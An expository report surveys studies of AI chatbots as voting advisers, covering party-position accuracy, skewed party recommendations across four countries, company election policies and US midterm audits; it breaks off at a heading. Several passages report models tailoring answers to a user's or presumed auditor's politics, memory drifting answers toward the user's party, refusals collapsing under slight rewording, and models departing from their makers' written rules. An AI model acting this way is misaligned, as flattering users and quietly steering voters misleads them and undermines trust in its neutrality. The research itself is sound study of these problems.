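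Assistants don't all lean the same way on every task. Fratzscher (2026), in *Die meisten KI geben fundierte und ausgewogene Politikempfehlungen*, asked five chatbots to act as economists and forecast how four possible German governments would affect 37 indicators, such as growth and wages. SuperGrok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, rated an AfD government the most effective on nearly half of the indicators, while ChatGPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Microsoft's Copilot didn't do so on any. Fratzscher suspects deliberate distortion, since SuperGrok relied mainly on the AfD's own documents. That choice of sources is good evidence that the answer was skewed, but it doesn't show whether anyone intended it.

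### Stating what the parties think

To match a voter with a party, an assistant needs accurate information about the parties' positions. Dormuth and colleagues tested two German election chatbots, Wahl.Chat and WAHLWEISE, which look up passages in party manifestos before they answer. They asked the chatbots where five parties stood on the 38 statements of the 2025 Wahl-O-Mat and compared the replies with what the parties themselves had said. Wahl.Chat's answers differed from the parties' in 25% of cases, and WAHLWEISE's in 54%.

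In most of the differences between Wahl.Chat's answers and the parties' own, one was neutral and the other took a side, but in 5.5% of cases Wahl.Chat reversed the party's position. The liberal FDP, for example, had agreed that new heating systems should still be allowed to run entirely on fossil fuels. Wahl.Chat answered that the party would probably oppose this, based on its support for climate-friendly technology.

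Errors at this rate could change which party a voter matches best. For one party, they amount to about seven statements that are off by one step and two that are reversed. Each one-step error is worth 1 of the 76 available points and each reversal 2, so if every error shifted the match in the same direction, it would be off by 11 points, or about 14 percentage points. In practice some errors would cancel out. But the best party in bpb's own example led the runner-up by less than 6 percentage points, so even a fraction of that error could put the wrong party first.

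Some differences were not mistakes, because a manifesto may not cover a statement that the party answered for Wahl-O-Mat. Wahl.Chat first inferred that the Greens would probably keep EU tariffs on Chinese electric cars. Two days later, it replied that the material contained no explicit position, which is more useful to a voter than a guess. But WAHLWEISE wrongly said that the SPD had no clear position on military aid to Ukraine, which the party's manifesto supported. WAHLWEISE's answers also depended on the wording of the question. They matched between 26% and 50% of a party's positions when neutral was an option, and between 47% and 58% when the question was only whether the party agreed.

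Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, ran a much larger party-position test on 39 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025. The models classified 4,788 answers that 64 parties had given to Wahl-O-Mat before the last four federal elections. The best two, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o Mini, got 67.1% right, compared with about a third for random guessing among three options. Many of the 64 parties are tiny, so accuracy may well be higher for the parties most people vote for.

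Using a larger model doesn't always help, since GPT-4o Mini did better than the larger GPT-4o. In the 2025 version of *GermanPartiesQA*, Batzner and colleagues report particularly low accuracy for centrist parties. Perhaps a model can guess the answers of a party at either end of the spectrum from its general ideology, but has more trouble with a centrist party, which sides with the left on some issues and the right on others. If so, voters near the centre would get the least reliable matches. Assistants that search the web should do better than models working from memory, but Wahl.Chat's results suggest that an assistant can still answer incorrectly when it has access to the right documents.

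### Telling the model who is asking

Sycophancy means fitting an answer to the user's views even when those views are wrong. Batzner and colleagues tested for it by repeating their questionnaire with an introduction such as "I am Friedrich Merz", followed by his party, gender, year of birth and profession. Introducing the user as Merz, who led the CDU/CSU group in parliament at the time, raised ChatGPT-3.5's agreement with the CDU/CSU from 54.7% to 63.4% and lowered its agreement with the SPD, the Greens and the Left Party. Introducing the user as Alice Weidel of the AfD raised agreement with that party from 43.3% to 54.6%, though the model still agreed more with the CDU/CSU.

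The researchers got similar results when they told the model to play the part, using the prompt "You are Friedrich Merz". They therefore prefer the term "persona-based steerability" to sycophancy, since a questionnaire can't show an intention to flatter. Another reason for caution is that a model given "I am Friedrich Merz" and a choice between agree and disagree may take this as a request to fill in the form on his behalf.

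Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, found much larger shifts in six frontier models, using American political questions instead of a VAA. When the user claimed to be a conservative Republican, the share of answers closer to the Democrats fell by 28 to 62 percentage points, and all six models ended up right of centre. Answers changed little when the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat. This asymmetry may be partly because answers already close to the Democrats have less room to move left.

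Törnberg and Schimmel suggest instead that when models are asked for their own answers, they may lean left partly in response to the presumed tester. The models named auditors, researchers or academics when asked who usually sends such questions. When asked which answer that person expects, they chose the Democratic one 75% of the time. These replies don't prove that the presumed expectation caused the models' own answers, but the large shifts make it hard to treat those answers as fixed opinions.

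An assistant's conditional voting recommendation ought to change with the views a voter has stated, but its account of a party's pension policy should be the same for everybody. If a voter says she is conservative but wants a higher minimum wage, the assistant should use her stated view on wages, not the one it expects conservatives to hold. The identity tests don't distinguish these cases, because they give the model only a label and none of the person's own views.

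### From a model's opinions to its advice

An assistant whose own answers lean left will not necessarily steer voters towards left-wing parties, because the congruence formula does not include the model's opinions. Suppose a voter opposes a motorway speed limit, wants nuclear power back and would turn asylum seekers away at the border. A model that answers the opposite on all three can still report correctly that Party A shares these views and Party B does not. A model with perfectly balanced opinions would give this voter a worse match if it wrongly recorded Party A as wanting a speed limit.

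GPT-4o's own answers leaned clearly left in two of the German studies, yet it ranked sixth of the 39 models in Dalerci and colleagues' party-position test. When Atkinson and Saproza gave Gemini 3 Flash the views of German voters, it recommended the AfD to 29% of them, compared with 19% under a standard matching rule, and the Left Party to 2% instead of 5%. This error favours the right, while the own-answer tests found a lean to the left. Atkinson and Saproza did not ask Gemini for its own opinions, so the comparison is between different models, but it is a clear reason not to predict a model's voting recommendations from its own answers.

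A model's opinions could still affect its advice where the voter hasn't stated a view, and most of all in an unconditional recommendation. Exler and colleagues point out that a political lean may also slightly slant a summary. But we can't tell from a model's own questionnaire answers whether an assistant would name a party, or which one.

The forced-choice format adds to this uncertainty. Röttger and colleagues, cited by Batzner and colleagues, found that making models choose between two answers tends to increase their agreement with left-wing parties. An ordinary user who asked DeepSeek V3 for its view would have read that an AI has no opinions, and would not have seen the 85% match with the Greens. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the Swiss referendums fell from 98% to 13% when the prompt included the full official text with arguments on both sides, so whether users get an answer can depend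 on how much they paste in. *Framing the Narrative* uses both multiple choice and free-text answers, because free text is closer to how people use assistants.

The party-position test is the most informative of the three about voting advice, because an assistant that gets the positions wrong cannot match voters reliably. But an assistant could get every position right and still fail to account for a voter's priorities or misinterpret what she said. Researchers have to test for these errors by giving the assistant a voter's views and checking which party it names.

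## Whether assistants match voters to the right party

Researchers have run such tests on voting in Denmark, Germany, Japan and the United States, and the Dutch data protection authority has run them for the Netherlands. In most of these tests, the assistants could tell whether a voter belonged on the left or the right, but recommended one party on that side to too many people. The aggregative case for recommending a party depends on how often assistants make this error and how much it harms the voter.

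Assistants do very well when the match is obvious. The AI Voting Advice Project's *LLMs as voting advice machines* describes a test in which 12 models read self-descriptions such as "I am socially and economically liberal" and could answer Democrat, Republican or that they could not assist. They declined about half the time, but all 700 of their recommendations went to the party the description pointed to. The test was easy because the descriptions almost name the party, and with only one party on each side, a model only has to tell left from right. In a country with ten or fifteen parties, it also has to distinguish between parties with similar positions.

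### Two parties for most Dutch profiles

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, set a harder test before the general election of 29 October 2025. Euronews (2025) reported that it gave four chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat) 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament and asked them for voting advice. The authority compared their advice with that of two VAAs, StemWijzer and Kieskompas.

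According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025), either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA came first in chatbots' voting advice in over 56% of cases, and in over 80% with one chatbot. DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) reports 30% for the PVV and 25% for GroenLinks-PvdA.

These figures are evidence of wrong matches because the authority used the same number of profiles for every party. If it had polled real voters instead, the two parties might really have been the closest match for more than half of them. Fifteen parties had won seats at the previous election. If each contributed 200 profiles, only 400 of the 3,000 belonged to the PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA, or about 13%. Even if the chatbots matched all 400 correctly, they also sent these two parties at least another 43% of the profiles (56 minus 13),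 which belonged to other parties.

One bad chatbot can't explain this. If all four gave the same number of answers and the worst was at 80%, the other three averaged about 48%, still far above 13%.

A simple count treats a near miss like a serious error. Someone whose best match is the liberal D66 may be almost as close to GroenLinks-PvdA and lose little by following advice to vote for it. But closeness doesn't excuse the results for the centre-right CDA, which the chatbots almost never named even when a profile matched its positions exactly, according to TRT World's *AI chatbots ‘unreliable and biased’ in election guidance, says Dutch watchdog*. All the major parties had ruled out an alliance with the PVV, so a CDA-minded voter who followed advice to vote for the PVV would have backed a party with little chance of governing.

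The authority attributes the skew to the way chatbots work and doesn't think anyone built it in on purpose. It repeated the exercise before the municipal elections of March 2026 with five chatbots, including Claude. They gave advice in 93% of cases. Welingelichte Kringen's *Chatbots die stemadvies geven, negeren lokale partijen, klaagt AP* reports that local parties made up only 1% of the chatbots' first choices, although these parties had won 36% of the vote at the previous municipal elections.

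The comparison with 36% is weaker evidence than the balanced profiles. A vote share doesn't measure how many of the test questions a local party fitted best, and people may choose a local party because they know the candidates. But 1% is so low that something other than matching probably kept these parties out. The chatbots may not have known that many of them existed, since they could hardly name any specific local party, according to Security.NL's *AP adviseert opnieuw om AI-chatbots niet te gebruiken voor stemadvies*. The authority suggests that their training data contain little information about such parties, and that this information may be out of date.

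AI voting aids built specifically for these elections also had problems. Ministerie van BZK's *Beantwoording Kamervragen Bikker (ChristenUnie) over het bericht dat AI-gegenereerde stemhulpen kiezers misleiden* (2026), a briefing note for the Dutch interior minister, mentions press reports of tools that showed nonexistent parties and asked about matters outside the council's powers. Most of the reports concerned keus.nl. Its maker took it offline, calling it an interesting experiment that still had too many flaws.

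Danish researchers found a similar skew using fictitious voters built from real candidates' answers to a voting questionnaire. They asked several models to recommend parties for these voters, using only what the models had learned in training. A good matching tool should send most candidates back to their own party or to one very close to it. University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that the models named the left-wing Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the right-wing Liberal Alliance disproportionately often. Some models never put the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first, although all three are established parties on the right.

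The models' own answers placed them near the Social Democrats and The Alternative, but neither party was among the three that the models recommended too often. This is another reason not to infer an assistant's advice from its opinions.

### One party for left-leaning profiles in Japan

In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) tested five models during the last week of the campaign for Japan's lower house election of 8 February 2026. They gave the models voter profiles, each with a gender, one of 11 regions and an urban or rural home. Most profiles also included one political opinion, which the voter called their most important policy. This was either a left-leaning or a right-leaning opinion on one of 12 issues. Together with a control version without any opinion, these combinations made 1,100 different profiles. The researchers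 repeated them across models and days to collect 36,300 responses. Each time, they told the model to search the web and then name one of eleven parties.

The voter's stated opinion affected the recommendation far more than anything else. A voter who opposed amending the constitution was 37 to 98 percentage points more likely to be recommended the Communist Party than a voter with no stated opinion, depending on the model. A voter who supported an amendment was 50 to 68 points more likely to be recommended the governing Liberal Democratic Party (LDP). Gender changed the LDP's share of recommendations by at most 7 points, and where the voter lived made no significant difference in most cases.

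A general preference for the Communists can't explain the result. When the voter gave no opinion, four of the five models named the party less than 2% of the time, and three named the LDP 40 to 50% of the time. A follow-up in March 2026 found the same pattern in GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Claude Opus 4.6, so it isn't limited to small or older models.

Miyazaki and Hall object that other parties held the same views. Reiwa and the Social Democrats are just as far left on the constitution and nuclear power, and the larger Centrist Reform party is also left of centre. According to Free Systems, a blog on which Hall discussed the study, pure policy matching would have spread the recommendations across these parties. The models instead recommended a single party, which holds about 0.9% of lower house seats.

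With only one issue, though, the congruence formula gives the same score to every party that takes the same position. If three parties oppose the amendment, a voter who opposes it and mentions nothing else is equally close to all of them, so an assistant that names the Communists has named one of the best matches. The error is in how it breaks the tie. If 300,000 such voters asked for advice, an assistant that broke the tie at random would recommend each party to about 100,000 of them, but one that always broke it the same way would recommend a single party to all 300,000.

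Individual voters can also end up with a poor match, because someone who opposes changing the constitution may disagree with the Communists about almost everything else. The assistant could have named all the tied parties or asked about another issue, but the prompt required a single party on the first line, so we can't tell from the experiment how often the models would have done either in an ordinary conversation.

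### What the models could read

Miyazaki and Hall trace the preference for the Communists to the sources available to the models. The party publishes a newspaper, *Shimbun Akahata*, on an open website, and its news stories and signed editorials look much like those of a commercial paper. Major Japanese newspapers have put up technical barriers to AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI companies, mainly to protect their copyright. A model that searches for a party's position on defence may therefore find plenty of material from the Communists and much less independent reporting.

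The links in the models' answers partly support this explanation. Party websites, especially the Communists', were the main type of source in 42% of GPT-5 Mini's answers, compared with 13% for national newspapers. In a separate experiment, the researchers asked models to sort 30 web addresses into news and public relations. The models reliably recognised newspapers and broadcasters but sometimes labelled party pages as news. Miyazaki and Hall acknowledge that this label is defensible for *Akahata*, but a reader who mistakes the paper for independent journalism will give its claims too much weight.

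However, Grok doesn't fit the explanation very well. The version that searched only the web relied mainly on national newspapers in 48% of its answers, more than any other model, and most often cited the business daily *Nikkei*. If open party websites were the main cause, Grok should have favoured the Communists less than GPT-5 Mini did, but the two versions of Grok had the largest increases in Communist recommendations. Gemini included links in only 0.1% of its answers, so its sources are mostly unknown.

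The best evidence that sources affect recommendations comes from comparing those two versions of Grok, which used the same model but searched different places. Adding posts from the social network X lowered the LDP's share of recommendations by 1.4 percentage points and the Communists' by 1.0, and raised Reiwa's by 1.9. These changes were small compared with swings of 37 to 98 points. Uneven access to sources probably contributed to the Japanese result. To find out how much, researchers could hide the Communist Party's site from half of the searches and compare the recommendations.

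Access can also be uneven by accident. *Gemeenten blokkeren ChatGPT zonder dat zelf te weten* (Hartholt, 2026) reports that AI-Checker.nl examined the websites of all 342 Dutch municipalities and found that dozens unintentionally blocked assistants such as ChatGPT and Perplexity, usually because of their web suppliers' security settings. Such blocks can only make local information harder to find, though this doesn't prove that they led chatbots to overlook local parties.

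Free Systems proposes that election commissions or nonpartisan organisations publish party positions in a standard format that every assistant can query. An assistant would then have the same kind of data as StemWijzer, and a party couldn't gain an advantage just by publishing more than its rivals. But better data would not stop a model from breaking every tie in favour of the same party.

### Gemini's advice to German voters

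Atkinson and Saproza used real people's views on taxes, immigration and climate instead of invented profiles, and measured how much the advice would have helped. Their 6,022 respondents also reported which party they voted for in Germany's 2025 federal election, but Gemini 3 Flash did not see this answer. The researchers used experts' ratings of seven parties' positions to calculate each voter's congruence with each party. They call the party with the highest congruence the expert model's choice.

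Two differences summarise the result for each voter:

$$\text{Congruence Gained} = \text{Congruence}_{\text{LLM}} - \text{Congruence}_{\text{Vote}}$$

$$\text{Congruence Missed} = \text{Congruence}_{\text{Max}} - \text{Congruence}_{\text{LLM}}$$

Here LLM (large language model) is the party Gemini named, Vote is the party the person had voted for, and Max is the closest party. Congruence Gained is positive if the advice would have brought the voter closer to their party and negative if it would have taken them further away. Congruence Missed is zero when Gemini's choice is as good as the expert model's, and it can't be negative, since no party is closer than Max.

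This example uses an invented voter. Positions run from 1 to 11, and the numbers in brackets indicate how important each issue is to the voter.

| | Immigration (5) | Climate (2) | Taxes (3) | Congruence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter | 9 | 4 | 6 | |
| Party the voter chose | 6 | 5 | 6 | −17 |
| Party Gemini names | 8 | 7 | 7 | −14 |
| Closest party | 9 | 6 | 8 | −10 |

Congruence Gained is −14 − (−17) = 3, and Congruence Missed is −10 − (−14) = 4. Gemini's recommendation improves on the voter's own choice but achieves less than half of the possible improvement of 7.

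Gemini's advice would have improved congruence for just over half of the real voters. It would have made no difference for just over a third, because Gemini named the party they had voted for, and would have reduced congruence for about 12%. The average gain was 7.84, roughly what a voter gets by moving to a party 1.5 steps closer on an issue of the highest importance. Gemini did as well as the expert model for just under 70% of voters and achieved less congruence for the other 32%.

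The predicted gain was 43% larger for people with the least interest in politics than for those with the most, and 32% larger for the least educated than for the most educated. Congruence Missed didn't vary significantly with interest or education, so Gemini's advice was about as accurate for the least interested and least educated voters as for everyone else. They gained more because their own votes had been further from their stated views. Older voters got slightly worse advice.

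Gemini's advice was also skewed. It recommended the AfD 29% of the time, well above the expert model's 19 to 20% and almost twice the 15% of respondents who said they had voted for the party. The expert model doesn't use people's votes, so its gap with Gemini can't be explained by AfD voters hiding their vote from the survey, though some may have done so. Like the Left Party, the BSW, a small party that combines left-wing economics with a restrictive line on immigration, was hardly ever recommended.

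Most of these errors kept the voter on the same side of politics. The additional AfD recommendations went overwhelmingly to people whom the expert model had matched with the conservative CDU/CSU or the liberal FDP. Most of the Left Party's matches went to the SPD. The main exception was a sizeable group whom Gemini moved from the SPD to the CDU/CSU.

Atkinson and Saproza asked Gemini for all the recommendations a second time. It named the same party for 85% of voters, and the parties' overall shares hardly changed, so the skew towards the AfD was not due to chance. But the other 15% got a different party from identical answers, which never happens with Wahl-O-Mat.

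The earlier illustration of one adviser with millions of voters assumed that 4% of those who took its advice were wrongly moved in the same direction. The share of voters Gemini matches with the AfD is about 10 percentage points higher than the expert model's. Not everyone would follow the advice, but the 4% assumption no longer looks exaggerated.

### How far to trust the German figures

The estimated gains are probably too large. People vote on pensions, foreign policy and candidates as well as on the three issues in the survey, so a competent tool that considers only those three will find a party that looks closer than the one they chose. BSW voters, for example, gained about 10 points more congruence from Gemini's advice than CDU/CSU voters did, after allowing for other differences. But many people supported the BSW because it opposed sending weapons to Ukraine, an issue the calculation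 leaves out. For them, the "gain" could mean voting for a party they reject on the issue they care about most.

Atkinson and Saproza acknowledge this and treat the measure as an initial test. If Gemini had done worse than people's own votes even on three issues, it would be unlikely to do well on thirty. It passed, which is encouraging, but we can't conclude that half of German voters chose the wrong party.

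The measure of error is also open to dispute. Congruence Missed assumes that the experts placed the parties correctly and that voters want the nearest party. On a scale where 11 is the most restrictive immigration policy, suppose the experts put the CDU at 8 and the AfD at 10.5. A voter at 9 is then closer to the CDU. If Gemini puts the CDU at 7 instead, every voter at 9 is closer to the AfD. Atkinson and Saproza mention such a difference as one possible cause of the skew. Another is that heavy press and academic attention makes the AfD appear more often in the training data. Dormuth and colleagues' tests of party positions suggest that Gemini could well be wrong, but the German data can't show whether it is.

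To save time, the researchers uploaded the voters in tables of 20 and had Gemini add a party for each voter, without comments. This may have made the task harder, because a model may judge a voter less carefully as one row in twenty than in a separate conversation. But the task may also have been easier than in ordinary use, because each row contained exact positions and weights, which no ordinary user supplies. People with little interest in politics gained most from the advice, but they may also find it hardest to place their views on taxes on a scale from 1 to 11. Whether they would gain as much in practice depends on how well an assistant can draw out their views.

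### Why the skews differ

The tests differ so much in design that one shouldn't expect them to find the same favoured party.

| Test | Information about the voter | Standard of comparison | Parties named too often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, 2025 | Profile typical of one party | StemWijzer and Kieskompas | PVV, GroenLinks-PvdA |
| Denmark, 2026 | A candidate's questionnaire answers | An even-handed spread over parties | Red–Green Alliance, Moderates, Liberal Alliance |
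| Japan, 2026 | One opinion, gender and place | Rival parties with the same position | Communist Party |
| Germany, 2025 election | Three positions and their importance | Expert-based matching | AfD |

Some of the variation comes from how much information the model is given about the voter. With a single opinion, several parties tie, so the result depends on how the model breaks ties. With three weighted positions, fewer parties tie, and the result depends more on where the model places the parties. The models' sources also differ, since the Japanese models searched the web during the campaign and the Danish ones relied on training data.

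The number of parties on each side also affects how accurate assistants appear. If they are good at telling left from right but poor at distinguishing parties with similar positions, they will look perfect in the United States and unreliable in the Netherlands. The results for Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast are at least consistent with this. Neither named a wrong party in the American test, but Gemini differed from the expert model for a third of German voters, and Grok recommended the Communists to left-leaning Japanese profiles. However, Gemini named a party only ten times in the American test, so its perfect record there is weak evidence of accuracy.

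Models may favour whichever party on each side appears most in the text they have learned from or can find. This would explain why they favour the PVV and the AfD, which attract enormous coverage, and neglect Dutch local parties, which attract little. It could also explain why they favour the Japanese Communists, a small party that publishes a great deal online. Denmark is harder to explain, because some models never put Venstre first even though it has led many governments. Models might also favour parties with distinctive positions because these are easier to identify from a few opinions, but that doesn't explain the results for the Moderates in Denmark or the SPD's gains at the expense of the Left Party in Germany.

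Whatever the cause, the direction of the bias varies by country. Assistants have matched too many people with the far right in Germany, the Communists in Japan, and parties at both ends of the political spectrum in the Netherlands. A company would therefore have to check how its model treats each party in each country, because moving the model a little to the right or left wouldn't fix the problem.

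### What a decisive test would need

A better test would have undecided voters talk to an assistant in their own words, with its normal search tools switched on. Each voter would also fill in a long questionnaire, so that researchers could calculate party matches under several published rules. A recommendation would count as wrong only if the recommended party scored clearly below another under every rule. The researchers would also report the size of the gap, so that readers could tell a one-point difference from a bad match.

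Researchers would also need to find out where an error arises. After recommending a party, the assistant could list the positions and priorities it attributes to the voter and the positions it attributes to each party. Researchers could enter these into the congruence formula themselves. An assistant that has recorded the CDA's policy wrongly needs better sources, and one that has misunderstood the voter needs to ask better questions. If every entry is right and the formula ranks the CDA first, but the assistant names the PVV, the error is in its final choice, and the developer could use a published matching rule for that step.

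The test would need two groups of voters. One would have equal numbers of supporters from each party, as in the Dutch study, to show whose supporters get bad advice, even if their party is small. The other would be a representative sample, as in Germany, to show how many votes the errors could move overall. Both groups should also use an ordinary VAA for comparison, because voters who get no recommendation from an assistant may well use a VAA instead. Researchers would have to repeat the test before each election with the assistants people are using then, because companies have already replaced most of the models in these studies.

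## Whether assistants withhold recommendations consistently

Researchers who test matching usually require the assistant to name a party. In ordinary use an assistant can decline, and anyone who thinks it should decline needs to know how reliably it does. In research on the 2026 US midterm elections, assistants mostly declined when voters asked whom to vote for without describing their views, but often named a candidate when voters did describe them. The companies' published rules barely address this difference.

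### What the companies have promised

In *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), OpenAI commits to keeping ChatGPT "objective by default, with the user in control". It says it designs the model not to manipulate users or hide relevant facts or viewpoints to nudge them, and that it wants people to "make their own decisions" in elections. OpenAI gave another reason for objectivity in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), which says that people use ChatGPT to learn and explore ideas, and that this works only if they trust it to be objective.

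The election page contains no explicit rule against naming a candidate. OpenAI forbids people to use its products for mass campaign messages for or against a candidate, but a private answer to one voter's question is hardly a campaign message. The general commitment doesn't settle the matter either, because "objective by default" suggests that ChatGPT should only compare the candidates, while "with the user in control" suggests that it should work out the best match if the user wants that.

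Anthropic has a similar aim. In *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), the company writes that Claude's answers should help people reach their own conclusions rather than steer them toward a viewpoint. It trains Claude to treat different political viewpoints with equal depth and adds explicit instructions on political neutrality to every conversation on Claude.ai, its consumer site. It does this because it believes assistants can be good for democracy if they answer election questions accurately and impartially. Prem and Kshirsagar (2026) note in *AI Election Policy*, a comparison of the companies' rules, that Anthropic also trains Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions. That description does not cover cases where a voter asks which candidate fits her views.

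Google has changed its policy most. According to Prem and Kshirsagar, in 2024 it generally restricted Gemini's answers to election questions and sent users to other sources. Gemini now answers them, and Google says its tools should be reliable and neutral on political questions and offer a range of perspectives. In *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, Bernard (2026) tried Google's products in June and found that the default search page still left out AI answers on elections, while Gemini and the search engine's AI Mode gave them.

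Prem and Kshirsagar found no published xAI policy on elections for Grok. The social network X has rules on misleading election content, but it is unclear whether they cover what Grok writes. Bernard cites a report in the San Francisco Standard that Grok will readily endorse candidates.

None of these policies specifies whether the assistant will name a candidate once a voter has described what she wants. Meanwhile, the companies have been training their models to refuse less. Bernard points out that OpenAI and Anthropic both count a refusal to discuss a political topic as a fault when they measure bias, and Financial Express' *Claude will answer ‘Where do I vote?’ and deliver election results* (2026) reports that Anthropic's latest models refuse fewer political requests. This training may well make models more likely to name a candidate too, unless developers separately train them not to.

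Even if a company's rule were clear, its assistant might not follow it. *SpecEval* (2025) compared the answers of 16 models with the written rules of the companies that made them, mainly using each company's own model as the judge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied 84% of the time on average and GPT-4.1 79%, with GPT-4.1 scoring lower on avoiding political manipulation. Those models are long out of date, so the percentages don't describe current assistants, but they are a reason to check what assistants do as well as what companies publish.

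### A refusal that didn't last

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Los Angeles voter Mia Taylor photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for, and Claude declined. It advised her to support Karen Bass only after Taylor, who calls herself a liberal Democrat, asked for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for help with strategic voting.

Both of Claude's replies to Taylor are defensible. An assistant learns nothing about a voter from a photograph of a ballot, so naming anyone at that point would have been an unconditional recommendation. By the end, Claude knew her politics and her goal. It is harder to defend leaving Taylor to find the fuller question herself. Robert Siebelink asked Claude which of the 61 candidates for governor of California best fitted his values, and the newspaper mentions no refusal.

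Chris Johnson, a libertarian in Atlanta, asked ChatGPT which candidates in Georgia's Republican primary were the most libertarian, a question about the candidates rather than his vote. ChatGPT resisted at first, but suggested Brad Raffensperger for governor after Johnson told it to go by the candidates' voting history. A refusal that covers this question but gives way after a small change in the request doesn't usefully separate recommendations from information. But reporters choose cases that make a good story, so a larger study is needed to find out how common this is.

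### When voters described their views

Researchers at Yale University ran such a study in October 2026. Asharq Al-Awsat, an Arabic-language newspaper, reports that it included about 2,500 adults in 35 states with Senate races, all of whom used chatbots at least once a week. They talked to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini as they normally would, over as many turns as they liked. Most wanted basic facts such as who was running, but 36% asked for help choosing a candidate.

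When users asked for a choice without sharing their own views, only Grok named a candidate with any regularity, in 14% of conversations. When they had shared their views, ChatGPT recommended someone in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%, with Grok and Gemini in between. Part of the difference may come from the users, who chose for themselves whether to share their views. People who explain their positions on healthcare and taxes probably also press harder for an answer.

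The assistants thus mostly withheld unconditional recommendations and often gave conditional ones. The aggregative view and the better arguments about authorship both favour roughly that division, so the jump from almost nothing to 79% is not in itself inconsistent. The difference between assistants is harder to reconcile with consistency. Voters who had shared their views were about twice as likely to get a name from ChatGPT (79%) as from Claude (40%), although OpenAI and Anthropic describe their aims in nearly the same words.

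The Yale team also noticed that an assistant's questions affect its recommendation, because it asks about only some issues and bases the recommendation on the user's answers. The same undecided voter could end up with a different candidate if the first question is about abortion rather than the border. The researchers did not measure how accurate or balanced the recommendations were, so the study doesn't show whether ChatGPT's readiness to recommend helped its users.

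### Two answers in 576

A Princeton audit from the last days of the same campaign seems to contradict Yale's figure. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), published on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes how 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine installed a browser extension between 31 October and 3 November. The extension sent political questions through their accounts and recorded the replies. It sent each question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off.

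A typical request for advice said the user cared most about the cost of living and asked whom to vote for in the Texas Senate race. ChatGPT usually set out the candidates' positions and left the choice to the user. Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, found an outright endorsement in 2 of 576 answers, or 0.3%.

The researchers repeated the audit with 167 users from 11 to 14 November, after the election, and put the questions in the past tense where that made sense. CITP Blog reports that ChatGPT named a better match in 34 of 616 answers, or 5.5%, about sixteen times the earlier rate. One answer called the Democrat James Talarico the closest match to the user's priorities, then gave a table of only his positions. Most of the 34 answers favoured Democrats. Half of the 34 came with memory on and half with it off, so ChatGPT's knowledge of the individual user doesn't explain the increase.

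ChatGPT may have become readier to recommend because nobody could act on the advice any more, which would be reasonable, or because the question had changed tense. The researchers can't tell which. Before the vote, 78% of the answers to requests for voting advice cited Democracy Works, a nonprofit that collects official voting information and supplies it to ChatGPT. Afterwards none did. OpenAI may have given ChatGPT cautious instructions for the election period and removed them when it ended. If so, the caution of early November applied only to one high-profile election, and a voter in a local contest the following spring could get a recommendation more easily.

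Answers that withheld a name still differed between users. The judges rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). Before the election, turning memory on moved answers towards the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, or about a tenth of a point on that scale. Answers with memory were at least one point closer to the user's party 19% of the time and at least one point further away 14% of the time, so most of the movement was noise, with a small drift towards the user's party. After the election the drift was 0.08 standard deviations, which could be due to chance.

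AI judges may have political leanings, but a constant leaning would affect their judgments of answers with and without memory alike. The order in which answers list the candidates can be measured without a judge. Among Democratic users, switching memory on cut the share of answers that listed the Republican first from 56% to 48%. The order of two names is not a recommendation, and its effect on any one voter is probably tiny, but users are unlikely to notice this influence, and a rule against naming candidates does not remove it.

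### How 79% and 0.3% can both be right

The two teams counted different things. Yale's figure is a share of conversations, and one recommendation anywhere in a conversation is enough. Princeton's is a share of single answers. If each answer has a probability *q* of naming a candidate, and the answers are independent, the chance of at least one recommendation in *n* answers is

$$P = 1 - (1 - q)^n$$

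At Princeton's rate of 2 in 576, a conversation of ten answers would have only a 3.4% chance of containing at least one recommendation. To reach 79%, each answer would need a chance of about 14%. Longer conversations therefore explain only a small part of the gap.

Much of the rest probably comes from what the user supplied. Princeton's questions stated a priority but no position. In the congruence formula, "I care most about the cost of living" gives the weight *w*ᵢ for one issue but leaves out *x*ᵢ, what the voter wants done about it. One voter with that concern might want lower taxes and another might want limits on prices, so no rule can match either to a candidate from the priority alone. To name a candidate, ChatGPT would have had to supply the missing position itself. Yale's participants could describe their positions as well as their priorities and ask for a comparison with the candidates'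 programmes.

The studies may also define a recommendation differently. Princeton's judges looked for an explicit choice of candidate. If the assistant in a Yale conversation remarked that one candidate was closer to the user on immigration and taxes, that could easily count as a suggestion about whom to vote for, though a strict judge might classify it as a comparison. Such remarks will come up more often in conversations with more turns.

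Timing could also matter, because Yale's fieldwork took place over several weeks of October and OpenAI announced only on 20 October that its Democracy Works integration was live. If ChatGPT's caution came with the integration, some of Yale's participants used a less cautious version than Princeton's did. Asharq Al-Awsat doesn't report whether participants used the consumer apps, which carry the companies' extra instructions. A team could measure how much each difference contributes by putting Princeton's questions and Yale's conversations to the same version of ChatGPT in the same week.

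### Developer access and the consumer apps

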